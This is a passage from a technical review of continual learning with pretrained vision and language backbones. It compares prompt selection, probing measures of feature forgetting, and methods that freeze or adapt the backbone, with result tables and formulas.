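| Trained head only | 83.1 | 66.0 | 49.8 | 63.7 | 55.1 | 70.3 | 74.6 | 36.5 | 94.7 |
| APER, first task only | 80.6 | 54.3 | 27.8 | 46.5 | 47.7 | 73.3 | 84.9 | 29.7 | 93.6 |
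| RanPAC, first task only | 87.0 | 69.8 | 47.4 | 63.4 | 57.9 | 77.2 | – | – | 95.1 |
| OnlyPrompt, all tasks | 87.0 | 72.1 | 55.0 | 66.4 | 61.4 | 70.1 | 81.4 | 46.6 | 94.4 |

Training the prompts on every task beat APER on seven of the nine benchmarks, often by more than ten points. It beat RanPAC on four, tied with it on CIFAR-100, and lost to it on OmniBenchmark and Caltech256. On ImageNet-A, tuning on the first task left APER 17 points below classifying with plain class means, so a small and unrepresentative first task can do lasting harm.

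The two missing results, which Thede and colleagues left out because they varied too much between runs, matter for the comparison with RanPAC. McDonnell and colleagues reported 88.7% on CUB-200 and 66.0% on Stanford Cars for the ridge classifier with random projection, without training the features. Classifying by class means scored about the same in both papers on both datasets, so the backbones were probably comparable. If so, the ridge classifier beats OnlyPrompt by 7 points on CUB-200 and 19 on Stanford Cars. Training on the whole stream is clearly better than tuning on the first task and then using class means, but its advantage over a good classifier on fixed features depends on the dataset.

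The difference between the OnlyPrompt and trained-head rows is the net gain from the prompts, which was 3 to 10 points on seven benchmarks and zero on OmniBenchmark and Caltech256.

### The case for selection

These results come from systems that selected prompts poorly or had nearly identical prompts, so defenders of prompt selection can argue that it helps when both problems are corrected.

HiDe-Prompt has the best record among the older methods. After each task, it retrains a separate network to identify the task, using artificial features sampled from stored statistics of all old classes. Le and colleagues found that it identified the correct task from a single CIFAR-100 image 76.27% of the time, far more often than DualPrompt did in tests by Park and colleagues. With batches of eight images, the rate rose to 99.97%. HiDe-Prompt reached a final accuracy of 93.63% with 0.85 points of forgetting,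 compared with 85.56% and 5.47 points for DualPrompt.

Voting across a batch inflates accuracy because a nearly perfect vote effectively gives the system the task identity. On CIFAR-100, Thede and colleagues measured 88.2% for HiDe-Prompt, but only 85.3% without retraining the head, which is below OnlyPrompt's 87.0%. On ImageNet-R, HiDe-Prompt still led by about 3 points without that step.

Le and colleagues' own method, PROTEUS, trains a separate LoRA module for each task and never updates the selection rule for old ones. After training a module, it runs the task's images through the adapted network and fits a mixture of Gaussians to their features. At test time, it runs each image through the network once with each module, and the image's vote goes to the module whose mixture best fits the resulting features. PROTEUS scored 94.00% on CIFAR-100 and 82.06% on ImageNet-R, again with votes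 over batches. Because each new task adds another pass through the network, selection for a batch of 32 images took 0.16 seconds after one task and 1.48 seconds after ten.

When Le and colleagues removed selection from PROTEUS and always used the last task's module, accuracy fell by 18 to 34 points, including a drop from 82.71% to 57.07% on ImageNet-R. This doesn't necessarily conflict with the experiments in which a single prompt did as well as ten, because the modules were trained differently. Park and colleagues trained their single prompt on the whole stream of tasks, while Le and colleagues trained the last module for the last task and then used it on all the others. Their test shows that PROTEUS depends on selection, but it doesn't show how well one module shared across tasks would have done.

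Another of their experiments shows that selecting the right module matters more when the modules are specialised. Enlarging the batches from 4 to 128 images improved the vote and raised PROTEUS's accuracy on ImageNet-R by 8.75 points. On CIFAR-100, DualPrompt's selection became perfect at 128 images, but its accuracy rose by less than one point because its prompts are so similar that choosing the right one hardly matters.

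PROTEUS can also collapse. Each new module may reuse parts of earlier ones, and a penalty keeps this reuse sparse. Without the penalty, the share of ImageNet-R batches assigned to the right task fell from 98.26% to 41.97%, and final accuracy fell from 82.71% to 30.49%, probably because the modules became too similar to tell apart. L2P could still work with nearly identical prompts because any of them suited any image.

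Other recent work, such as *Learning Probabilistic Prompt for Continual Learning*, tries to fix collapse by keeping the prompts distinct. Its method replaces each fixed prompt vector with a Gaussian distribution, mixes the distributions according to how close they are to the query, and draws the image's prompts from the mixture. The resulting prompts are more diverse than those of earlier methods, and the reported accuracy is higher. The method also penalises sudden changes in the distributions, which protects old knowledge directly, so the gain may not come from diversity alone.

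*Rehearsal-free and Task-free Online Continual Learning With Contrastive Prompt* (Wang, Deng and colleagues, 2025) handles streams without task boundaries by giving each class its own prompt and key and classifying by class means. Learning new classes therefore doesn't overwrite earlier classes' prompts, and there is no trained head to overwrite. But choosing the right prompt becomes harder, because it requires identifying the right class, which is the classification problem itself.

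Li, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Is Parameter Isolation Better for Prompt-Based Continual Learning?*, argue for sharing prompts between tasks. Their method, Hash, keeps one pool of prompts but gives each task its own small router, which picks and weights a few prompts for each image. Hash lowers the scores of the prompts that earlier tasks used most and makes smaller updates to them. It builds on HiDe-Prompt's task identification, so it still has to recognise the task to choose a router.

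In their comparison on ImageNet-R, five methods with separate prompts for each task forgot 2.8 to 6.0 points, and four earlier methods with shared prompts forgot 5.2 to 7.2. But VPT-CPG, which shares its prompts and forgot the most, had a final accuracy of 78.63%, higher than the 77.15% of the most accurate method with separate prompts. Hash reached 79.02% with 2.63 points of forgetting.

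## Probing studies: whether the features or the classifier forget

The ablation experiments never trained the backbone's own weights, so any forgetting not caused by added classes had to come from the head, the prompts and the keys. In most probing studies, by contrast, the backbone trains on every task and accuracy on old tasks collapses. Researchers then test whether the features have lost the information or the head no longer uses it correctly. Freezing the backbone's weights can only prevent damage to the features.

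### How to score features without the deployed head

The simplest test is a linear probe. Davari, Asadi and colleagues (2022), in *Probing Representation Forgetting in Supervised and Unsupervised Continual Learning*, fix the network after training, fit a new linear classifier to its features using an old task's training data, and measure how far that accuracy falls as later tasks arrive:

representation forgetting of task j = p(j, j) − p(k, j)

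Here the probe accuracy p(k, j) is the accuracy on task j of a new classifier fitted to the network's features after task k. According to *Preserving Linear Separability in Continual Learning by Backward Feature Projection* (2023), a new classifier can score much higher than the trained head on the same final features, which led some researchers to place catastrophic forgetting mainly in the last layer. But the same paper found that protecting the features during training gave much higher probe accuracy on Split CIFAR-10 than plain fine-tuning, so plain fine-tuning must have damaged the features too.

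Probe accuracy can overstate what the deployed system retains, because the probe trains on old data that the system no longer has. *Improving Representational Continuity via Continued Pretraining* (2023) gave every method a small share of the data to tune on at test time, and the advantage of popular replay and regularization methods largely disappeared. A probe can also score well on partly damaged features, because it uses whichever ones still separate the classes. If it chooses only among one task's classes, it cannot measure confusion between tasks.

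The alternative is to measure class separation without training a classifier, for example by clustering the feature vectors and checking how well the clusters match the true classes. This can make the features look worse than they are. Suppose two classes differ by 1 in one feature, while an irrelevant feature varies by 10 within each class. A linear probe learns to ignore the irrelevant feature and separates the classes, but a clustering algorithm will probably group the examples by that feature.

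### Three measures on ten language models

In November 2026, Kim and colleagues scored the same language models with the deployed head, with a new linear probe, and with clustering. They built five task streams from seven text datasets.

| Stream | What the model classifies | Classes | Tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topic3 | Topics of texts from three datasets | 25 | 5 |
| CLINC150 | Requests to a dialogue system | 150 | 15 |
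| Banking77 | Requests to a bank | 77 | 7 |
| FewRel | The relation between two entities in a sentence | 80 | 8 |
| TACRED | The relation between two entities in a sentence | 40 | 8 |

Four of the ten main backbones that Kim and colleagues tested were encoders (BERT and RoBERTa, each in two sizes), which pass features to an ordinary classifier. The other six were small generative models from the Pythia and Qwen families, with 70 to 600 million weights. These generate the name of the class, so their head is the output layer that scores every token in the vocabulary. Kim and colleagues trained each backbone on the tasks in sequence, both with plain fine-tuning and with several methods that replay old examples or train the model to match an earlier version's outputs.

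They measured stability by backward transfer and plasticity by the improvement on a task from training on it:

learning gain = (1/(T−1)) × (sum over j ≥ 2 of a(j, j) − a(j−1, j))

They call this quantity forward transfer, although it differs from what most people mean by that term.

The three measures differed widely on the same models. After plain fine-tuning of the generative models, the deployed head lost 86.7 points on average. The probe's backward transfer stayed close to zero for most models and methods, and the clustering score fell by an amount in between. Kim and colleagues then calculated the correlation between backward transfer and learning gain across datasets and methods for each backbone. A negative correlation means that runs that gained more from new tasks also tended to lose more on old ones.

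| | Mean correlation | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Deployed head | −0.13 | −0.52 to 0.43 |
| Linear probe | −0.19 | −0.62 to 0.65 |
| Clustering | −0.74 | −0.93 to −0.43 |

The clustering row covers 150 combinations of ten backbones, five clustering algorithms and three scoring rules, and the correlation was negative in all of them. With the head and the probe, the correlation was positive for all four encoders and negative for all six generative models.

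Part of the negative correlation under clustering comes from how the two quantities are calculated. The term a(j, j) counts negatively in backward transfer and positively in learning gain, so random error in it moves the two in opposite directions. If the three accuracies in the formulas were independent and equally variable, the correlation would be about −0.5 even with no real trade-off. Most of the encoder values, between −0.43 and −0.75, are not far from −0.5. The generative models' values, from −0.70 to −0.93, are stronger evidence of a trade-off. Kim and colleagues acknowledge the shared term and base their argument on comparing the measures. All three measures share the term, but only clustering gave a consistent sign. They also tested 27 more combinations of model, dataset and method, scored without clustering. The correlations were again negative, from −0.50 to −0.87, and were strongest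 for nearest-class-mean accuracy.

When they told the encoders which task each text came from, the head's backward transfer rose to nearly zero. Most of the head's loss in the class-incremental setting therefore came from competition between classes from different tasks, as expected from the logit-masking experiments. The negative correlation in the clustering scores remained.

### What LoRA changes in the features

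Kim and colleagues included LoRA and prompt tuning on Llama-3.2-1B, a generative model with about a billion weights. This part of the study is closest to the frozen-backbone methods for images. The table compares LoRA with plain fine-tuning of the whole model, in points. The class-mean columns use the accuracy of a nearest-class-mean classifier on the features.

| | Head: loss | Clustering: loss | Clustering: gain | Class means: loss | Class means: gain |
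|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banking77, LoRA | 86.1 | 1.9 | 2.7 | 3.9 | 6.3 |
| Banking77, full | 82.4 | 3.7 | 6.1 | 2.3 | 6.7 |
| CLINC150, LoRA | 89.0 | 8.9 | 6.5 | 3.8 | 2.4 |
| CLINC150, full | 55.4 | 5.6 | 6.3 | 1.6 | 2.8 |
| TACRED, LoRA | 76.5 | 10.7 | 2.4 | 6.3 | 4.1 |
| TACRED, full | 72.1 | 14.6 | 4.4 | 6.0 | 3.6 |

With LoRA, accuracy through the head fell by 76.5 to 89.0 points, while neither feature score fell by more than 11. Freezing the pretrained weights and training only small low-rank updates did not protect the deployed system from forgetting.

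Kim and colleagues point to Banking77, where LoRA lost less than full fine-tuning by the clustering score and gained less than half as much. They conclude that such methods make the features more stable but less plastic. The clustering scores on TACRED fit this, but on CLINC150 LoRA lost more than full fine-tuning and gained about the same. Measured by class means, LoRA lost more on all three streams. The gap between head and features is large on every measure, but whether LoRA makes the features more stable depends on the measure and the stream.

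Prompt tuning lost only 19 to 50 points at the classifier head, but its final accuracy was between 4.6% and 10.2%, so it had learned little that it could forget. Among plainly fine-tuned models with up to 8 billion weights, larger ones kept more of the old class structure but did not gain much more from new tasks.

### Retraining only the head

If the features are mostly intact, replacing the output layer should recover the lost accuracy. Kim and colleagues tested this on three generative models. They froze the backbone after it had trained on the whole stream. For each task, they then trained only the output layer for up to three passes over that task's training data, tested the model on the task, and restored the old output layer. Joint training reached 96.38% on average.

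| | Deployed head | Retrained head | Share of the gap to joint training recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 11.07 | 74.73 | 74.6% |
| L2KD | 40.72 | 95.56 | 98.5% |
| LAMOL-KD | 40.63 | 94.14 | 96.0% |
| PCLL | 41.63 | 94.51 | 96.6% |

The last three methods generate imitation examples of old tasks and also use distillation, which trains the model to match a teacher's outputs. Their features came within about two points of joint training. After plain fine-tuning, a quarter of the gap remained. It was about zero on TACRED and 44 points on FewRel, with nearly the same values for all three models.

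These percentages probably overstate how much of the problem is in the head. Just before each test, the output layer was trained only on data from the task being tested. This pushes its answers towards that task's class names and nearly tells it the task, so the result includes few mistakes between tasks. Kim and colleagues describe the test as an oracle-style diagnostic for this reason.

They also tested a version that a real system could use, which retrains one head for all tasks on a memory of roughly one example per class and tests it on all classes together. On Llama-3.2-1B, across four dataset-method pairs, final accuracy rose from 35.92% to 59.72%, and backward transfer improved from −69.74 to −17.10. If joint training reaches about 97.6%, as in their other runs, retraining the head closes only about 40% of the gap. The head was surely not the best possible with only 64 to 180 examples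 in total, so the share of the gap caused by the head probably lies between this figure and the oracle result.

### Why frozen features score zero on plasticity

Kim and colleagues also ran two methods whose features never change after the start. One is SEQ*, which trains the backbone on the first task, freezes it, and then trains only the classifier. The other is the version of KLDA that averages several copies. The correlation analysis leaves out both because their stability and plasticity scores are exactly zero.

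The zero follows from subtraction. If the network gives the same features for an input before task j, after task j and at the end of the stream, then any score that depends only on those features has the same value all three times:

a(j−1, j) = a(j, j) = a(T, j)

Both differences are zero for a frozen backbone, however good or bad its features are. A frozen backbone that separates the new classes with 95% accuracy from the start has a learning gain of 0, while a trainable one that improves from 40% to 60% has a gain of 20 points. A gain of zero therefore shows that training did not improve the features, but it does not show whether they needed improvement.

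The frozen features lacked little that these text streams required. Averaged over the five streams and three models, SEQ* had a final accuracy of about 66% and KLDA about 95%, little more than a point below joint training. KLDA achieved this in the ordinary class-incremental test, without the oracle's advantage. Both methods keep the backbone frozen, so most of the 29-point difference between them probably comes from the classifier. Kim and colleagues' results tables also list a backward transfer of 0.00 for both methods. This must be the score of the features, since the classifiers would normally lose some accuracy as classes are added.

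An older study, *Is forgetting less a good inductive bias for forward transfer?*, measured plasticity in a way that does give credit for good features. It froze the network just before each new task, fitted a temporary classifier to between 5 and 100 examples per class of that task, and used the classifier's test accuracy as the score. Methods that forgot less scored higher, the opposite of the trade-off that Kim and colleagues found. The two results do not conflict, because the older study measured how useful the features already were for the next task, while Kim and colleagues measured how much training on that task improved them.

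The networks in that study were ResNet50 models, an older kind of image network, and some started from ImageNet pretraining. Among these, one method was an exception to the pattern. It first trains a classifier for each new task and only then fine-tunes the whole network. It forgot more of the continual tasks than some other methods, but it transferred better to new tasks and kept more of its ImageNet accuracy. Retaining what the network learned in pretraining therefore seems to help with new tasks, which is the best argument for freezing in these studies.

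### Overlap between old and new classes

Forgetting can also occur when neither the features nor the prompts change. Tran, Phan and colleagues (2024) showed this with HiDe-Prompt in *Leveraging Hierarchical Taxonomies in Prompt-based Continual Learning*. They gave the system the right prompt for every test image, so its features for an old image were the same as when it learned the task. The measured shift in the first task's features was zero on CIFAR-100, ImageNet-R and CUB-200.

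Tran and colleagues then compared two heads on the first task's test images. The head trained only on that task's classes stayed equally accurate through the whole sequence. HiDe-Prompt's usual head, which chooses among all classes seen so far, became substantially less accurate on the same images. They attribute the drop to overlap between the features of old and new classes. In their CIFAR-100 sequence, oak trees arrive in task 1 with mice and porcupines, and no other class so far resembles them. Willows arrive in task 2 and pines in task 3, and both have features close to those of the oaks.

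The small head's accuracy necessarily stays level, because a fixed classifier on fixed features always gives the same answers. The experiment shows that the loss from added classes, which is provable for class means, is also substantial in a strong prompt method. It doesn't show that overlap causes all of the drop, because HiDe-Prompt retrains the head for all classes on artificial features, so the drop also includes the head's own errors. A linear probe fitted to the real features of all classes would separate the two causes, since it could not remove true overlap.

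The prompts may add to the overlap. The task 1 prompts were trained without any willows or pines, so nothing pushed the oak features away from the willow and pine features. Tran and colleagues' own method therefore trains the prompts to separate similar classes. It groups the class names into a hierarchy with ChatGPT's help and puts extra weight on distinguishing classes on the same branch, such as oaks, willows and pines.

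### Freezing a segmentation model part by part

In *Revisiting Continual Semantic Segmentation with Pre-trained Vision Models*, Zhang, Ren and colleagues (2025) went from probing forgetting to trying to reduce it. Semantic segmentation assigns a class to every pixel. The continual version is harder than image classification because the labels at each step cover only the new classes and mark everything else, including objects from earlier steps, as background. The usual score is mean intersection over union, which is the area where the predicted and true regions for a class overlap, divided by the total area they cover, averaged over classes.

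They fine-tuned two pretrained networks, ResNet101 and the transformer Swin-B, on Pascal VOC (20 classes) and ADE20K (150 classes). After each step, they also trained a probe on the frozen features to predict all classes. The deployed model's score collapsed after the first step. The probe's score stayed high and nearly constant for Swin-B on Pascal VOC and fell modestly after the first step in the other cases.

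To find the source of the collapse, Zhang and colleagues calculated the average feature vector of each class and its cosine with each class's weight vector in the classifier, then measured how these cosines changed over later steps. Relative to the features, the weights of old classes moved far in the deployed classifier and much less in the probes. They conclude that the classifier drifts away from features that remain usable.

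They then froze one part after another, starting from the second step. The table gives the scores for Swin-B on the longest Pascal VOC sequence, in which the model learns ten classes first and then ten more, one at a time. The first column also includes the background.

| | First ten classes | Added classes | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything trains | 6.3 | 5.7 | 6.0 |
| Backbone frozen | 26.0 | 6.0 | 16.5 |
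| Backbone and old classifiers frozen | 54.8 | 48.9 | 52.0 |
| The same, with classifiers for future classes set up in advance | 62.5 | 53.0 | 58.0 |
| Joint training | 80.4 | 79.7 | 80.1 |

Freezing the backbone alone raised the score by 10.5 points, and freezing the old classifiers as well raised it by another 35.5. The added classes gained almost nothing from freezing the backbone alone, presumably because each became an old class one step later and its classifier weights were then overwritten. This is the most direct evidence in these studies that freezing the backbone addresses only part of the problem. The two gains don't measure exactly how much each part contributes, though, because Zhang and colleagues did not try freezing the old classifiers while the backbone kept training. Fixed classifiers probably need fixed features to work well.

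Freezing also hurt performance on new classes when there were fewer, larger steps. With 15 classes first and five more in a single step, the best frozen version scored 57.7 on the new classes, while a method that kept training the backbone, with safeguards against forgetting, scored 70.8. With 19 classes first and one more, the scores on the new class were 51.9 and 70.2. The old classes dominate the average over all classes, so on that measure the frozen version was only 2.7 points behind in the first case and 0.3 points ahead in the second.

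On the long sequence, the frozen model was also 22 points below joint training, although probes on the same kind of backbone scored well. Neither the features nor the classifiers for the first ten classes had changed since the first step, so most of the 18-point shortfall on those classes probably comes from competition with the added classes.

### What a fresh probe can hide

The case against the head depends heavily on probes, and probes can give the features credit they haven't earned. Hess, Verwimp and colleagues (2023), in *Knowledge Accumulation in Continually Learned Representations and the Issue of Feature Forgetting*, argue that one has to compare the loss with what the features had gained from the task in the first place:

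relative forgetting of task j = (a(j, j) − a(k, j)) / (a(j, j) − a(j−1, j))

As an invented example, take a task with five classes. The classification head scores 20% before training on the task, 80% after it, and 25% after later tasks, so it loses 55 of the 60 points it gained, or 92%. A probe on the features might already score 60% before the task, because the network learned useful image features from earlier tasks, then 75% after it and 62% later. The probe loses only 13 points, but that is 87% of the 15 points it gained.

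Hess and colleagues trained networks from random weights on 19 tasks of five MiniImageNet classes each. For all but the first few tasks, the features lost nearly all of what each task had added, about the same proportion as the classifier head lost.

The features seemed to forget the early tasks less, so Hess and colleagues tested whether they retained what the network had learned from those tasks. For each of the first nine tasks, they trained a second network on the same sequence without that task and compared the two networks' probe accuracy on it. Right after the task, the network trained on it scored 12 to 23 points higher. At the end of the sequence, the difference was 0.1 to 2.3 points, mostly within the margin of error. Nearly everything a probe could recover at the end could therefore have been learned from the other tasks alone.

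The loss also slowed learning in general. Hess and colleagues compared the single network with an ensemble of copies saved after each task, like the one in *Forgetting, Plasticity, and Co-Observation*. After the first task, accuracy on a task outside the sequence improved by 27.4% with the ensemble and by 9.3% with the single network. Of the ordinary methods they tried, distillation from the previous network came closest to the ensemble.

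This reply applies only partly to pretrained backbones, which have far more useful features before the first task and so have less to gain from each one. But the same comparison of gains and losses changes how the LoRA results on Llama-3.2-1B look. Measured by class means, LoRA gained 6.3 points and lost 3.9 on Banking77, gained 2.4 and lost 3.8 on CLINC150, and gained 4.1 and lost 6.3 on TACRED. The two averages cover slightly different tasks, so the comparison is rough, but on two of the three streams the features ended no better for the old tasks than before training on them. Even small losses in the features can cancel everything that training added, and a frozen backbone would have done about as well on those two streams. With replay, full training of the same model came out ahead on all three streams, by between 0.3 and 20 points, so the features can improve if something protects them.

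Finer measurements also show that some features are lost and others survive. In *Lost or Hidden?*, Filus, Corizzo and colleagues (2026) trained ResNet18 image networks on sequences of two or ten tasks and broke the features down with sparse autoencoders, small networks that rewrite a feature vector as a longer list in which only a few entries are active. Each entry often corresponds to a recognisable visual pattern. Many patterns from an old task seemed to vanish after later training, but a single linear map from the new features back to the old ones restored a large share of them, so the features had partly just moved. Over ten tasks, more patterns disappeared, and the map gradually restored fewer of them for plain fine-tuning and two of the three protective methods. The study sets a very low bar for counting a pattern as still decodable, since a classifier only has to predict it with any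 success at all. Fitting the linear map also requires old data, as a probe does.

Forgetting also depends on how long training continues. Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, trained small transformers on an artificial grammar with known rules, then fine-tuned them on text that omitted some of the rules. The models soon stopped using the omitted rules in their own writing. They could still interpret those rules in a given text, and their internal features still represented an omitted rule and a kept one with the same meaning as equivalent. That broke down only after orders of magnitude more training steps. A model trained on two languages and then fine-tuned on one behaved similarly.

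In Luo and colleagues' experiments, the time until the outputs changed grew in proportion to 1/η, where η is the learning rate, and the time until the features degraded grew in proportion to 1/η². Dividing the learning rate by ten would delay the change in outputs tenfold and the damage to the features a hundredfold. Probing after a short sequence of tasks may therefore miss damage that appears later. A penalty that pulled the weights back towards their pretrained values delayed or prevented the damage, which suggests that a backbone can keep its features for a long time without being completely frozen.

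## Frozen and adapted backbones compared directly

The surest way to measure the effect of freezing is to run the same method with the backbone frozen and with it adapted. Several groups have done this since 2023. Freezing lowered accuracy by about a point on some datasets and by more than 15 on others, depending mostly on how well the pretrained features already suited the new images.

### The domain gap

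SimpleCIL trains nothing, so its accuracy roughly indicates how well the pretrained features fit a benchmark. In *Adapt before Continual Learning*, Lu and colleagues use its final accuracy to sort benchmarks by their distance from ImageNet. They count CUB-200, VTAB, CIFAR-100 and OmniBenchmark as close, with SimpleCIL scores of 73% to 87%. They count ImageNet-R, ObjectNet and ImageNet-A as far, with scores of 49% to 55%.

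Low accuracy is an imperfect sign of distance, though, because datasets also differ in difficulty. VTAB has only 50 classes, while ImageNet-A has 200 and its photographs are unusually hard. The accuracy gained by training the backbone on the new data is a better measure. In McDonnell and colleagues' experiments, joint training of the whole network beat class means by 5 points on CUB-200, 10 on CIFAR-100, 21 on ImageNet-A and 25 on ImageNet-R, which roughly matches that grouping. The gain was largest on Stanford Cars, at 49 points. ImageNet includes photographs of cars, so the backbone probably struggles with the fine distinctions between car models rather than with the kind of image.

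Both readings need labels, but *First Session Adaptation* (Panos, Kobe and colleagues, 2023) proposes a measure that uses only unlabelled images to predict whether adapting the backbone will help.

### Adapting the backbone before each task

ACL, a method from Lu and colleagues, adds a step before an existing continual-learning method. When a new task arrives, ACL first trains the whole backbone, along with any prompts or adapters, for one pass over the task's data. It then freezes the backbone, and the existing method learns the task as usual.

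The loss in the first step uses fixed targets. Before adapting, ACL computes the average feature vector p_c of each class c in the new task. It then trains the backbone to minimise

loss = −log [ exp(cos(f*(x), p_y) / τ) / (sum over classes j of exp(cos(f*(x), p_j) / τ)) ]

where f*(x) is the image's feature vector in the changing backbone, y is its class, and τ is a constant set to 0.1. The loss pulls each image towards the old average of its own class and pushes it away from the other averages.

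Lu and colleagues prove two bounds. For plasticity, they rewrite the loss as

loss = log [ 1 + (sum over wrong classes j of exp((cos(f*(x), p_j) − cos(f*(x), p_y)) / τ)) ]

If the classifier gets an image wrong, at least one wrong class scores at least as high as the right one. That class adds at least 1 to the sum, so the loss on that image is at least log 2, or about 0.69. The error rate is therefore at most the average loss divided by 0.69, so an average loss of 0.1 means an error rate of at most about 14%. The bound applies only when the classifier chooses among the new task's own classes.

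For stability, with all vectors scaled to length one, they use

‖f*(x) − f(x)‖² ≤ 2‖f*(x) − p_y‖² + 2‖f(x) − p_y‖²

The second term on the right is fixed, and training shrinks the first, so the features of current-task images cannot move far from where they began. The inequality does not cover images from earlier tasks, which are the ones that matter for forgetting. ACL also does not update the class averages or other statistics that the host method stored for old classes. The case for its stability therefore rests on the experiments.

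Lu and colleagues added ACL to six methods: L2P, DualPrompt, RanPAC, FeCAM, SSIAT and MOS. FeCAM, like RanPAC, works mainly on the classification head, while SSIAT and MOS tune adapters. The backbone was a ViT-B/16 pretrained on ImageNet-21K and then on ImageNet-1K. Results on ImageNet-R and ImageNet-A are means over five task orders. The table gives final accuracies with 20 classes per task, before and after adding ACL.

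| Host method | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-A | ObjectNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| L2P | 71.91 → 75.47 | 42.58 → 48.65 | 55.91 → 58.49 |
| DualPrompt | 69.43 → 74.97 | 45.35 → 53.22 | 53.99 → 57.19 |
| FeCAM | 60.39 → 65.82 | 33.43 → 41.28 | 54.38 → 56.57 |
| RanPAC | 76.07 → 79.14 | 58.16 → 64.45 | 63.79 → 64.92 |
| SSIAT | 78.76 → 79.13 | 59.57 → 63.91 | 64.63 → 65.22 |
| MOS | 74.07 → 77.03 | 57.71 → 62.87 | 62.75 → 60.06 |

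ACL improved every method on ImageNet-R and ImageNet-A, by up to 7.87 points (DualPrompt on ImageNet-A). With 10 classes per task, the gains on these datasets were similar, from 0.75 to 7.61 points.

Before adaptation, the frozen methods lost about 10 points to forgetting on ImageNet-A. The identity for final accuracy implies that L2P learned each new task to only about 52% accuracy and RanPAC to about 67%. Weak learning was therefore a larger problem than forgetting, at least for L2P. ACL improved learning and kept forgetting about as low as before.

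ObjectNet is the exception. MOS lost 2.69 points there, while RanPAC and SSIAT gained about one point or less. Lu and colleagues do not explain the loss. SimpleCIL scores almost the same on ObjectNet as on ImageNet-R, so its accuracy does not reliably predict how much a system will gain from adaptation.

How much a method gains from ACL also depends on how good the method was to begin with. L2P with ACL reached 48.65% on ImageNet-A, slightly below the 49.24% SimpleCIL reached without ACL on the same backbone, and FeCAM stayed further below. SimpleCIL gained more than most of the other methods when Lu and colleagues added ACL to it, rising from 61.35% to 73.93% on ImageNet-R and from 49.24% to 56.88% on ImageNet-A.

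Three weaker versions of ACL scored lower than the full method with every host tested: one with an ordinary classification loss, one that adapted on the first task only, and one that adapted the prompts or adapters with the backbone frozen. Training the prompts or adapters for more passes did not close the gap with full ACL, and neither version improved much after two passes. This is the paper's most direct evidence that freezing itself, rather than too little training, limits these methods.

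The result carried over to other pretrained models. With a backbone pretrained only on ImageNet-21K, adaptation gained 2.4 to 5.7 points on ImageNet-A. With CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions, adapting the image encoder raised final accuracy on ImageNet-R from 71.70% to 74.98%. Adaptation needs about 7 GB of extra graphics memory. Lu and colleagues chose all the test datasets for their large domain gap, so the results do not show whether adaptation is worthwhile when the gap is small.

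### Changing five per cent of the weights

In *Sparse Tuning Enhances Plasticity in PTM-based Continual Learning* (PTM stands for pretrained model), Zhang, Fan and colleagues introduce MIST, which also adapts the backbone before each task and then refreezes it, but changes only a small part of it. MIST uses a loss that draws together the features of images from the same class and separates those from different classes. Before each task, it selects the 5% of weights to which this loss is most sensitive. It trains those weights for 20 passes through the data, but leaves a random 90% of them unchanged in every batch, so each step changes about 0.5% of the backbone.

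They tested six host methods on five datasets, each in ten tasks. Two of the hosts show the pattern in final accuracy.

| | CIFAR-100 | CUB-200 | ImageNet-A | ImageNet-R | Stanford Cars |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleCIL | 81.3 | 85.6 | 48.5 | 54.3 | 27.8 |
| SimpleCIL with MIST | 82.1 | 86.8 | 55.3 | 72.2 | 43.5 |
| RanPAC | 90.8 | 88.9 | 61.4 | 77.9 | 74.6 |
| RanPAC with MIST | 92.4 | 90.4 | 62.5 | 81.0 | 76.4 |

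Adapting the backbone improved SimpleCIL by about one point on CIFAR-100 and CUB-200, 7 on ImageNet-A, and 16 to 18 on Stanford Cars and ImageNet-R. Freezing the backbone therefore hurts a class-mean classifier very little when the features already fit the data, but a lot when they don't. RanPAC, which has a better head and tunes on the first task, gained only 1 to 3 points on any benchmark.

The same experiments show that adapting the backbone can easily reduce accuracy. When Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned all the weights in the ordinary way before applying RanPAC, its final accuracy fell from 77.9% to 36.7% on ImageNet-R and from 74.6% to 11.2% on Stanford Cars. Training fewer weights did not by itself prevent the drop, since training a random 5% gave 11.8% on ImageNet-R. Training the weights that MIST selects with an ordinary loss gave 66.8%. MIST's own loss raised this to 76.7%, still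 below RanPAC alone, and adding random skipping of weights raised it to 81.0%.

They also tested how much of its general ability the backbone kept. After each ImageNet-R task, they froze the backbone and trained a new head on all of Stanford Cars. With the ordinary tuning strategies, Stanford Cars accuracy kept falling as the backbone trained on more ImageNet-R tasks, so it was losing features it would have needed later.

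ACL changes all 86 million weights and still helps RanPAC, probably because it trains for one pass instead of many and its targets are fixed points in the old feature space. The way the weights change therefore seems to matter more than the number that change.

### Adapting on the first task only

First-session adaptation avoids this danger by tuning the backbone only once. Panos and colleagues argue that adaptation matters most in the first session, when the backbone meets the new domain, and that the ideal features change less between later sessions. Their method trains the backbone on the first task with a temporary linear head, then discards the head, freezes the backbone, and classifies by linear discriminant analysis. For small first tasks, they keep the weights fixed and train only a few parameters that scale and shift the network's activations.

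The method improved on the best earlier results in 15 of 16 settings, and Panos and colleagues concluded that existing ways of continuously adapting a backbone were not working as expected. That was a fair reading in 2023, but they assumed that all sessions come from the same dataset, and the method depends on the first task being typical of the rest.

Lu and colleagues ran the five variants of APER, the version by Zhou and colleagues, on ImageNet-A, where the first task is a poor sample, with 20 classes or only 10. All the systems in the table classify by class means.

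| | 10 tasks of 20 classes | 20 tasks of 10 classes |
|---|---|---|
| SimpleCIL, no training | 49.24 | 49.24 |
| APER, all weights tuned | 51.74 | 50.44 |
| APER, scaling and shifting | 50.24 | 47.93 |
| APER, adapters | 49.22 | 49.23 |
| APER, prompts at the first layer | 46.90 | 45.61 |
| APER, prompts at every layer | 46.11 | 42.15 |
| ACL, adapted before every task | 56.88 | 55.18 |

Halving the first task lowered the scores of four variants, and when that task had 10 classes, only the variant that tunes all weights beat an untuned backbone. The adapters made practically no difference. Thede and colleagues likewise found that first-task tuning left APER below plain class means on this dataset. On ImageNet-R, first-task tuning helped, and the best variant reached about 70% against SimpleCIL's 61.35%. However, ACL led the best variant by 3.9 to 5.1 points on both datasets. These tests also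 reverse part of the 2023 conclusion, because adapting on every task can beat adapting once if the training is gentle enough.

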